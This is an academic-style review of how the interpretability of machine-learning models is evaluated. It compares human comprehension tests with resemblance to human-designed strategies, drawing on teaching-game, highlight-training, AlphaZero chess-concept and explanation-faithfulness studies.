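One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the predictor has to learn what they mean. Poché and colleagues show that explanations can then score well through a different kind of leak, by revealing what the labels mean. They tried an "explanation" that only named the predicted class, for example by linking Class_0 to "surgeon". It beat every real concept-based explanation, despite revealing nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend that every test with hidden class names include this kind of baseline, several predictors, and many examples that the classifier gets wrong. Their predictors were fairly small language models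 that did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of explanations.

People did better in a recent study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), than in the earlier ones. They saw a yes-or-no question and the answer of a "robot", which was really GPT-4, and predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. There were 50 first questions with seven variations each, and the instructions told people to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own. They predicted more accurately when they could read the model's explanation of its first answer.

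Explanations also helped two language models on the same kind of test. The weaker one gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15, largely because the stronger one already predicted well without explanations. A gain measured on one predictor therefore can't be used as a substitute for the gain that people would get, even when both improve. It is also unclear how much of people's improvement came from learning about the model. An explanation that mentions a cheetah's top speed would help someone answer the question about the sports car, whichever model wrote it. Giving some people an explanation from a different model would help to separate what they learn about the model from what they learn about the subject of the question.

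## When resemblance and teaching success agree or disagree

A teacher can do well on both of the measures that Milli and colleagues used, on only one of them, or on neither. The table gives a case for each of the four combinations:

| | People learn more | People learn little |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons match the human-designed strategy | Images with shared properties | Lines with two typical lengths |
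| Lessons don't match it | A rectangle's centre and one corner, for people who know the rule | Private codes from joint training |

For the images, resemblance and teaching success agree, though modestly. The network followed the human-designed strategy in 87% of its lessons, and people who saw its images classified 76% of new images correctly, compared with 71% for people who saw random ones.

In the line task, the network's lines were close to the two peaks, as the human-designed strategy requires, but people got only 18% of the concepts right. They still did better than people who saw random lines, so the teaching counts as a failure only if we judge it by the score alone.

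Resemblance and teaching success disagree more clearly for a learner who assumes a single peak and accepts only the lengths between the two lines she sees. For the six concepts in the test whose peaks are not neighbours, she fails even if the teacher matches the human-designed strategy perfectly by showing her exactly the two peaks. She would also fail with random lines, so the perfect match doesn't help her.

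The private codes are in the last cell by presumption, because no people saw the jointly trained teacher's examples.

Milli and colleagues' results contain very little evidence about how often the measures agree. They tested two kinds of lesson on people, the network's and random ones, in two tasks. The network's lessons scored higher on both measures in both tasks. If the measures were unrelated, and each kind of lesson was equally likely to score higher on either one, then network lessons that scored higher on one measure in both tasks would still have a one-in-four chance of doing the same on the other.

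### A rule that people have to be told

The centre-and-corner teacher always shows the centre of the rectangle and then its top right corner. A learner who knows this can find the bottom left corner by going from the given corner to the centre and then the same distance again. If $m$ is the centre and $k$ is the given corner,

$$\text{opposite corner} = 2m - k$$

For the rectangle with corners at (0,0) and (6,4), the centre (3,2) and the corner (6,4) determine the opposite corner (0,0), so the learner recovers the rectangle exactly. But the corner measure gives this lesson a lower score than one that places two corners inaccurately, at (1,1) and (5,4), because the centre is half a diagonal away from every corner.

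Someone who assumes the careless points are opposite corners draws a rectangle with an area of 12, half of the true 24. The measure therefore ranks the two lessons in the wrong order for people who know the centre rule, but probably in the right order for people who don't, since they would be likely to draw a rectangle with an area of only 6 from the centre and the corner.

If having to tell people the rule did not count against the teacher, nearly any code, including a private one, would pass as interpretable once someone wrote down the key. "Take two opposite corners and shift them three units to the right" is just as short as the centre rule. Even the numbered lists that learning theorists worry about would work on people who had copies of them.

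But the corner strategy also depends on people's expectations, which they acquired before the experiment. Some drawing programs let users draw a rectangle outwards from its centre, and someone who regularly uses one might guess the rule. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition requires understandable terms, and a sentence about the centre and a corner seems to qualify.

It makes more sense to consider how much instruction a strategy requires. The centre rule takes one sentence and covers every rectangle. A list for the feline categories would need 57 entries and would be useless for parrots. Milli and colleagues could not work out a rule for the jointly trained teacher's points, so they had none to give people. A rule can also be easy to state but magnify mistakes when used. If the teacher places the centre half a unit off, the learner's opposite corner ends up a whole unit off, whereas an error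 in a corner that the teacher shows directly stays the same size.

An experimenter could measure how much the lessons depend on the explanation by testing people before and after they hear the rule. The comparison group would need instructions too, such as being told that its points are random points from inside the rectangle. Otherwise the difference between the groups would reflect the explanation as well as the examples. A teacher whose lessons work only after the explanation is interpretable in a weaker sense than one whose lessons work immediately, and comparing the results from before and after the explanation shows how much weaker.

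The experiments with people may include a real case of this combination. In Mac Aodha and colleagues' study, an algorithm called STRICT tended to pick odd images, yet people learned to classify eye scans much better from its choices than from random ones. Nobody compared its choices with a human teacher's, so we don't know how unusual they were.

### Explanations trained to teach a network

Studies of highlighted words provide some evidence that teaching success and resemblance go together. In Pruthi and colleagues' test, researchers compare existing ways of producing highlights by how well they help a student network learn to predict a classifier's outputs. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) also trained the program that produces the highlights, so that the student would learn as much as possible. They then checked whether the highlights had become more like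 those people make.

The training has two levels. Let $T$ be the classifier, $S_\theta$ the student and $E_\phi$ the program that highlights words for the classifier. The student also produces highlights of its own, $E_S$. On the inner level, the student learns from a set of training texts:

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(S_\theta(x), T(x)) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(E_S(x), E_\phi(x))\right]$$

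The first term is small when the student's output is close to the classifier's. The second is small when the student highlights the same words as $E_\phi$, and $\beta$ sets how much this matters. (Training also adjusts the student's highlighter, which the formula leaves out.) On the outer level, the highlighting program changes so that the trained student does better on other texts, where it gets no highlights:

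$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x), T(x))\right]$$

The classifier never changes. Training a new student to completion for every small change in $\phi$ would take too long, so Fernandes and colleagues keep one student and alternate between updating it by one step and updating the highlighting program by one step.

This looks a lot like joint training, so we might expect a private code. Fernandes and colleagues mention an earlier method with this problem, which trained highlights directly to make the classifier's output predictable. It sometimes learned to mark only punctuation or very common words, and those marks leaked the classifier's output.

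Two features of the new method probably prevent this. First, the student has no highlights when it takes the test, so a leak would not improve its score. Second, the highlighting program can only adjust how much each of the classifier's attention heads counts. Each head is a component that gives every word a weight. For film reviews there are 48 heads, so the program has 48 numbers to adjust and cannot assign an arbitrary meaning to an arbitrary word.

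The table compares the method, called SMaT, with five fixed ways of producing highlights. Three use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's representation changes slightly, and two average the attention heads. The middle columns show how often the student matched the classifier after training on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 film reviews. The last column compares the highlights with words that people marked in another set of film reviews. It gives the probability that a marked word gets more weight than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance.

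| Highlights | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% | n/a |
| Size of gradient | 81.7% | 83.0% | 84.8% | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 84.8% | 81.2% | 83.8% | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% | 0.53 |
| Attention, all layers | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% | 0.68 |
| Attention, last layer | 80.9% | 83.2% | 91.5% | 0.61 |
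| SMaT | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 0.73 |

SMaT taught the student best, and its highlights agreed most with people's, although its training used no human highlights. Fernandes and colleagues also checked each head against the human highlights, and the best one reached 0.75. So human-like highlights were available among the heads, and SMaT came close to them through training only to help the student.

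The two measures agree less consistently for the other methods. After 1,000 reviews, ranking all six methods by teaching success gives the same order as ranking them by agreement with people, except that two adjacent methods are swapped. After 500 reviews, however, gradient times input is the second-best teacher, even though its agreement with people is about at chance level.

For images, there were no human highlights to compare with, so three volunteers ranked four kinds of explanation by how closely they matched the way the volunteers would explain a similar decision. SMaT came first by a wide margin. The volunteers didn't know which method had produced which explanation, but there were only three of them, all graduates or graduate students whom the researchers knew. Despite their clear preference for SMaT, its advantage in teaching was much smaller here. Its students matched the classifier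 at most 0.6 percentage points more often than students taught with attention averaged over all layers.

The third task was to judge the quality of translations. With 4,200 training examples, SMaT and the size of the gradient taught best, and their highlights of the original sentence also agreed most with people's. But their agreement scores were only 0.66 and 0.67, and neither SMaT nor any fixed method scored above 0.60 for the translated sentence.

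Fernandes and colleagues conclude that a student's success is a good proxy for human-like explanations. Their results on film reviews support this, and those on the other two tasks support it weakly. But all the students were networks, so the results don't show that people learn more from highlights that resemble their own. They also don't show that successful teaching leads to resemblance in general, because Milli and colleagues' jointly trained teacher taught its student well with examples that meant nothing to anyone else. The results probably differ because mixing 48 attention heads leaves much less room for a private code than choosing examples freely does.

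### Seeing the same things as similar

Sucholutsky and colleagues also found that resemblance helps teaching, this time with people as learners. Their experiment varied a different kind of resemblance, representational alignment, which is how similarly the teacher and the learner arranged the items on their grids.

This similarity is between representations, not strategies. A teacher can use a sensible strategy, such as picking the most central item of each class, and still mislead a learner whose representation places that item elsewhere.

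The finding helps explain when the two measures should agree. If the learner and the designers see the same things as similar, an example that looks well chosen to the designers will probably teach her well. Otherwise, the example can score well for strategy similarity but teach her little.

The human results have other limits besides the unclear pattern for classes arranged in columns. Sucholutsky and colleagues varied the teacher's error rate after the experiment, so their comparison between an error-free teacher and a better-aligned one with 40% errors is partly a calculation. Participants also couldn't find out how reliable their teacher was, and each got only one lesson. In a longer course, learners might adjust to a teacher who sees things differently, or stop believing one who makes many mistakes.

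In simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues also gave the teacher a model of each student's grid and let it choose examples to suit the whole class. With one student, this worked as well as perfect alignment. Because one set of examples had to serve students with different grids, average accuracy dropped quickly as the class grew, then levelled off. The simulated students gave each item the label of the nearest example, which people often didn't do. But the same difficulty arises whenever an experimenter shows the same lesson to 30 or 40 people and reports an average, which can be low even when the lesson worked very well for some of them.

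### Human concepts in a chess program

Chess is a harder test because the strongest programs play far better than people, and what they have learned may not resemble human knowledge. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on any human games.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people already had. Some came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose designers wrote formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility. The researchers coded others themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a linear formula to predict it from the network's activity and tested the formula on positions from human games. Many concepts became predictable as AlphaZero trained. The relative piece values estimated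 from its evaluations also approached those that chess players use.

AlphaZero's resemblance to human players was incomplete. As AlphaZero improved, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict from its network, then harder again as AlphaZero grew stronger still. Early recorded human games nearly all begin with the king's pawn, and players adopted a wider range of first moves over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero started with all first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted from the network's later layers remained unexplained.

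A method that starts from human concepts can find only those concepts, and a successful prediction doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses the concept when it picks a move. The study measured only resemblance, not teaching, because it had no learners. Its closing question is whether people could learn something new from the network. Several of the same researchers then tried to find out, including Been Kim, who had proposed the definition of interpretability with Doshi-Velez.

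### Teaching grandmasters what human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero plans by exploring possible continuations. For each position, they compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and looked for a direction in the network's activity that separated them. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept, and positions in which it separated good continuations from bad ones as examples of that concept.

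Most candidates were of no use. Some applied to only one position and others were already familiar, so Schut and colleagues used two filters.

The teachability filter tested whether another AI could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on the final version's preferences in some of these positions, then had to find the final version's move in others. Schut and colleagues compared it with a student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

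The filter for novelty tested whether human games represented the concept poorly. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted the main directions of activity for each set. They then tried to rebuild the concept's direction $v$ from $k$ directions of each kind. If $u^h_i$ are the directions from human games and $u^a_i$ those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

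$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u^h_i\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u^a_i\Big\rVert^2$$

The score is positive when human games give the worse reconstruction. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, and fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

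A concept that passes is rare in human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, but a grandmaster may still understand it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of the discovered concepts combine familiar ideas in ways that seem new. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked a black pawn into advancing, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

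Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles from the same concepts, all without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
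| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the paper, gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%. That would be 7 of 16, and it fits the 6-point gain that the journal version reports.

All four players improved, together solving 13 of 52 puzzles in the first phase and 24 of 51 in the last. But each concept had only four puzzles per phase, so a single puzzle changed three of the players' scores by about 8 percentage points, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. Assigning puzzles to the phases at random prevents deliberate bias, but with sets this small it can easily leave one set harder than the other.

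Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32, however the changes were spread across the concepts. The gain might still be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.32, but a simpler test that only counts rises and falls gives a p-value of about 0.11. The results are encouraging but much less certain than the published error suggests.

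An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This standard is reasonable because AlphaZero is stronger than any person, though a different move may sometimes have been just as good. The test also resembles one of simulation accuracy, because the grandmasters were in effect predicting AlphaZero's moves. A player could improve by noticing that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, surprising moves, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues concede that the lessons may have primed the players in this way, but think this less likely with people who routinely look for unusual ideas.

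A control group would help to settle this, but they describe none for the human experiment. The AI student's experiment had one, and it showed that training on a concept's positions also made the student better at random positions from AlphaZero's games, so at least some of what it learned was general. The same could be true of the grandmasters. Adding a control wouldn't require more world champions, who are hard to recruit, because each player could also solve puzzles from a concept that another player was studying, both before and after the lessons. If those scores rose as much as the scores on the player's own concept, the improvement would be due to practice, priming or easier puzzles.

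The experiment also can't show whether the teachability filter selects concepts that people can learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed it. Testing the filter would require some players to study concepts that the AI student had failed to learn.

The grandmasters initially agreed with AlphaZero on only a quarter of the puzzles, so if the gains are real, people can learn from a network whose choices differ from their own. This is close to the combination of low resemblance and high teaching success, but it differs from the centre-and-corner case, in which the teacher conveys an ordinary rectangle in an unusual way. AlphaZero's chess was unusual, but the lessons used a long-standing method of chess teaching, in which students try a set of puzzles on one theme and then study the solutions.

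## Whether comprehension or resemblance should decide

If the grandmasters did learn from AlphaZero, whether it was interpretable to them depends on whether comprehension or resemblance should be the test. Milli and colleagues don't argue for one over the other, but we can set out the argument each would need.

### The argument from comprehension

1. Interpretability is a relation between a system and a person.
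2. The best evidence that a person has understood something is what she can do afterwards.
3. Therefore, tests of what people can do should decide whether a system is interpretable to them.

The claim that interpretability is a relation follows from Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, which requires terms that a human can understand. Some researchers who study vision networks build it into their measurements. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), people study reference images for one unit of a network, a component that responds more strongly to some images than to others. They then predict how it responds to new images, and the share of correct answers is the unit's interpretability score. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) argues that measuring human judgement is more practical than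 waiting for a definition of "interpretable", because attempts to find necessary and sufficient conditions for everyday categories have often failed.

Tests should measure people's performance rather than their opinions because explanations convince people too easily. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

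One objection is that the argument does not specify what the person has to understand. Someone can learn "red" and still not know which images the network would show for "square". An experimenter could answer this objection by testing whichever kind of understanding the claim is about. For example, people could be asked to pick the network's images for "square" from several pairs, and a person who had noticed that the images in each pair share only the required properties would do well. Milli and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results support a claim about the lessons but not about the network.

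Another objection is that the results depend on who takes the test. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect this. Someone making a decision at a patient's bedside has little time to study an explanation, whereas a scientist may spend hours on one. Experts also group information into larger units, and may prefer a bigger model that confirms facts they know. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. A given method helped people much more in some scenarios than in others.

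If interpretability is a relation, we should expect this variation. A textbook in Portuguese is readable to some people and not to others, but we can still measure how well each group reads it. Researchers then have to name the audience, the task and the time allowed whenever they call something interpretable, and scores from different audiences are hard to compare.

### Persuasive and unfaithful explanations

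A more serious objection is that people may do well with an explanation that misrepresents the model. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation is as accurate as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some accuracy to suit the user. A researcher can do this without being dishonest, for example by cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that people can follow it.

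Studies have shown that people understand and trust models more when the models match what they expect. If their expectations are wrong, an explanation may score better in a test on people because it agrees with their mistake. For example, one model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk. A doctor would probably find an explanation of that model more convincing if it left out asthma, although asthma is what she most needs to know about. Herman adds that researchers tend to publish and copy the methods that score best, so the field could unintentionally end up favouring explanations that match people's expectations. Herman's position paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

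Herman suggests two remedies. One is to build the most accurate explanation first, check it against the model without human subjects, and simplify it for users only afterwards. Researchers could then see how much accuracy the simplification costs. The other is to write the user's expectations into the objective that the explanation minimises, as a term

$$C_{\text{user}} \sum_i \left(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat y_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\right)^2$$

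Here $y_{\text{user}}(x_i)$ is the output that the user expects for input $x_i$, and $\hat y_{\text{expl}}(x_i)$ is the output that the explanation predicts. The weight $C_{\text{user}}$, between 0 and 1, is how much the user trusts her own judgement over the explanation. A larger weight moves the explanation closer to her expectations, but this effect is at least explicit and adjustable by researchers. Herman concedes that finding out what users expect takes a lot of resources, and that any expectation left out of the formula would still cause bias.

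*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) similarly distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. In one example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning that the model never used.

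They conclude that people should not judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also reject users' performance as evidence, using the example of an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they perform better, accepting more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

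In an extreme case, suppose the system answers yes-or-no questions, is right 75% of the time, and highlights punctuation exactly when it is wrong. A user who always accepts its answer is also right 75% of the time, while a user who reverses the answer whenever she sees highlighted punctuation is right every time, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

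This user has correctly learned when to trust the system, which is useful, but she hasn't learned how it works. Testing whether she can predict the system's answers might not reveal this. If she knows the correct answer and sees that punctuation is highlighted, she can tell that the system got it wrong. Withholding the highlights during the test, as Pruthi and colleagues did, would keep her from relying on this clue.

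A person could score perfectly on that test while reasoning differently from the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption, which they do not endorse, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They want measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or group of inputs, rather than a verdict of faithful or unfaithful.

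The problem is less pressing for the teaching game because the teacher's photographs are meant to convey a concept, not to explain the network. It becomes relevant only if someone takes successful lessons as evidence that people understand the network.

### Predictions, decisions and ratings

Researchers usually respond to worries about persuasion by scoring what people do, not how they rate the explanation. They must still choose whether to have people predict the model's output or make their own decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared these two tasks in online experiments about food.

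In both experiments, people saw pictures of 24 plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each one. A simulated AI gave an answer for each plate and was wrong for a quarter of them. For half of the plates, it explained its answer by showing four others it had classed as similar, and for the rest it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

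The 183 people in the prediction experiment also saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 65 people saw the AI's answer and explanation before giving their own answer. Another 19 saw the AI's answer without an explanation, and 18 had no AI help.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction: people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
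| Decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision: people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar plates, while people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists. Trust followed the same pattern. But the ingredient lists were worse at helping the people making decisions notice the AI's mistakes. When the AI was right, the small difference between the two kinds of explanation was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

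These results support scoring decisions instead of ratings, but they give less support for scoring predictions. The prediction scores were tied, so they didn't indicate that one kind of explanation would help people more when the AI was wrong. The prediction task may also have been a poor test of understanding. The true fat content was on the screen, so anyone who assumed that the AI was always right would have predicted 75% of its answers, but people predicted only 64%.

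The explanations improved people's decisions, but people still did no better than the AI alone. They got 46% right on their own, 68% with the AI's answers, and 74% with explanations as well. Someone who copied every AI answer would have got about 75%.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the experiments differed because of the effort involved. Predicting an AI from its explanations requires reading them, but someone making a decision can skip them. The researchers also asked 11 people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction experiment, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay more attention.

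Milli and colleagues' subjects also had to pay attention, because they had only the examples to learn from. Their scores measure what people can learn from the network's lessons when they study them. People who could skim the lessons might learn less.

In the food experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations for a simulated AI, so there was no real model for the explanations to represent faithfully or unfaithfully. The two tasks also had different participants and different pay. The results show that a good result on a prediction test doesn't guarantee better decisions, but not that prediction tests are generally misleading. Prediction tests are still needed to show that people can predict a model, but showing that explanations improve decisions requires testing those decisions.

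### The argument from resemblance

1. People already understand the strategies that they design.
2. If a network's strategy resembles one of these, people will understand it in the same way.
3. Therefore, resemblance to a human-designed strategy should decide whether the network's strategy is interpretable.

This argument explains why the lesson for "red" is easy to follow. We can recognise it as a sensible way to teach without running an experiment.

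The argument's weak point is that it uses "people" to mean both the researchers who design a strategy and everyone who has to learn from it. In the line task, these two groups apparently expected different kinds of concepts.

The reference strategy also rests on the researchers' intuition. Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that much evaluation relies on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Their complaint covers tests in applications and proxies such as sparsity, not just resemblance. They don't dismiss intuition, because the people who find these notions reasonable are human, and so are the right audience for the question. But intuition gives us no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes. Similarly, strategy similarity gives us no way to tell whether a match in 87% of image lessons is better or worse than points 2.41 units from the corners of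 a rectangle.

Researchers could base the reference on what other people do, though Cakmak and Thomaz's workers showed that people often teach badly without instructions. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) warns that in complicated tasks, different groups of users may mark different things as important. So the audience matters for resemblance too, even if the researchers never mention one.

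Similar choices can also come from a different process, such as looking up memorised corners in a table, which would be useless for a new rectangle. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a comparable case in which a separate program learns to write explanations from human-written examples. Its explanations may sound just like a person's, but nothing in this training ties them to the model's decisions. For the same reason, they argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human answers as the standard. Such answers reflect what people think the model should do, and researchers need faithful explanations of its mistakes too.

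Finally, resemblance penalises strategies that are unfamiliar but easy to learn, such as showing a rectangle's centre and one corner. The argument for resemblance is that people will understand strategies like their own. They may understand other strategies too, so a low score is weak evidence that a strategy is uninterpretable.

Defenders of resemblance can reply that once researchers have fixed the reference, they can score thousands of lessons in seconds and get the same result each time. Researchers can also see where a strategy departs from the reference, such as when a teacher's points are always too close to the middle of the rectangle, whereas a low score on a human test is harder to diagnose. These are good reasons to measure resemblance, but they don't show that it should decide when it conflicts with people's performance.

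### Resemblance as a proxy

Treating resemblance as a proxy for comprehension can reconcile the two positions. Doshi-Velez and Kim generally want researchers to validate a proxy first, but they allow exceptions for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

They also suggest that researchers could look for good proxies by building a large table, with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and in each cell a score for how well the method helped people with the task. Statistical analysis could then find a few underlying factors that explain most of the scores, much as a shop predicts what a customer will like from other customers' purchases. Filling in the table would take a lot of work because each cell requires its own experiment.

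Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, tried something smaller that still shows how much work is involved. (Doshi-Velez and Kim were both among the authors.) They wanted a model $M$ that was accurate on the data $X$ and also easy for people to follow:

$$p(M \mid X) \propto p(X \mid M)\,p(M)$$

The first factor on the right is high for accurate models. The second is high for models that people can follow, and Lage and colleagues estimated it from how long people took to work out the model's output. If $\bar t(x,M)$ is the average time for input $x$, and $t_{\max}$ is a cap on the time, then

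$$p(M) \propto \mathbb{E}_x\left[t_{\max} - \bar t(x,M)\right]$$

with times over the cap counting as zero. The models in the human experiments were decision trees, which lead the reader through a series of questions to a prediction. One set of trees predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, and the other whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The procedure was as follows:

1. The computer trained a large collection of different trees and kept only accurate ones.
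2. People received one of these trees and answered eight questions about what it would predict.
3. From the times so far, a statistical model estimated the average time $\mu$ for every untested tree and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that estimate.
4. The computer chose the tree with the lowest $\mu - \sigma$, which favours trees that are probably quick to read or that it knows little about. People then answered questions about that tree, and the cycle continued for ten rounds.

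Before this, Lage and colleagues had compared four common proxies by computer: the number of nodes in the tree, the number of features it uses, the average number of steps to a prediction, and the average number of features along the way. The best tree by one proxy could rank far down by another. Measuring the right quantity on a few inputs was often better than measuring the wrong one precisely, which supports using small human studies over exact but unvalidated scores.

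In the human experiments, people answered faster in later rounds. The procedure settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and on one with the fewest features for the income data. This suggests that no single proxy works for every task. Lage and colleagues also cite a case where doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

But the evidence is thin. Only nine people took part for mushrooms and seven for incomes, all of them machine learning researchers, and the differences were not statistically significant. A reviewer, in the reports published by NeurIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, noted that none of the trees chosen with human help beat the ones chosen by a proxy. The reviewer also asked whether the measure took mistakes into account, since people might read a tree quickly and get it wrong. (In fact, the subjects answered more than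 85% of the questions correctly.)

A pilot study on Mechanical Turk shows why larger samples don't necessarily solve the problem. For one tree, 33 workers took an average of 31.6 seconds per question, with a median of 26.9. For another, 24 workers averaged 30.9 seconds, with a median of 30.3. The second tree was slightly faster by the average but slower by the median, so the pilot couldn't establish which was easier. A full run with groups of this size would have cost about $1,000. Lage and colleagues recommend testing the people who will use the model, because they are likely to be more patient and to know the task better.

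The reviewer suggested validating a proxy more directly by giving people models that vary along it and measuring how well they perform. For strategy similarity, an experimenter could start with two opposite corners of a rectangle and move both points a fraction $s$ of the way towards the centre. If the diagonal has length $D$, the distance from the reference strategy is $sD$. Resemblance predicts success for a learner who takes the points for corners, because she draws a rectangle with $(1-s)^2$ of the true area, which is 56% at $s = 1/4$ and 25% at $s = 1/2$.

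The proxy also works for her with the centre-and-corner lesson, which is as far from the reference as the lesson with $s = 1/2$ and gives her the same 25%. But it fails for people who know the centre rule, so a test on those who don't could validate the measure only for that group.

Some proxies fail when researchers compare them with people. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) covered parts of images according to three explanation methods and measured how well people and a classifier could still recognise what was there. People's accuracy clearly depended on the method, but the classifier's accuracy gave no clear ranking, so researchers who tested only the classifier would have missed the difference.

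*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of methods that describe in words what a model's components do, finds that human evaluation is less common in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, than in related research on language. It suggests this is because components that do several things are difficult and expensive for people to label, and because researchers in this area have mostly written explanations for experts who debug models.

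If we use resemblance as a proxy and validate it with tests on people, the compromise favors comprehension, which remains the final criterion. This seems right, because a strategy that nobody could follow would not be interpretable in any useful sense, even if it resembled a human one. Someone who prefers resemblance loses little in practice, since she can still use it for most of the work once it is validated. She needs further human tests only when the audience or the task changes, or when a strategy is unlike any that people have tried.

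### Lessons that adapt to the learner

A fixed reference strategy is harder to use when the lesson changes with every learner. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should teach people about itself in conversation. The model would track what the user knows, offer help without being asked, and adapt its explanations, so that the user gradually understands its behavior better.

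One of their hypothetical examples is a chess program built on a language model, which would extend the AlphaZero study. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then give an unfamiliar concept a name, such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, and answer questions about them.

Good human tutors also adapt to their pupils, so there is no single reference to compare such a conversation with, and evaluation depends mainly on comprehension. Nobody can observe a user's mental model directly, so Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the user can predict the concept in new cases, such as whether the model would rate an answer as good. The user guesses a value $\hat c$ for an input $x$ and output $y$, and the researcher compares it with the true value $f(x,y)$. When the researcher can't compute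 $f$, they can instead measure the user's success in a real task, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

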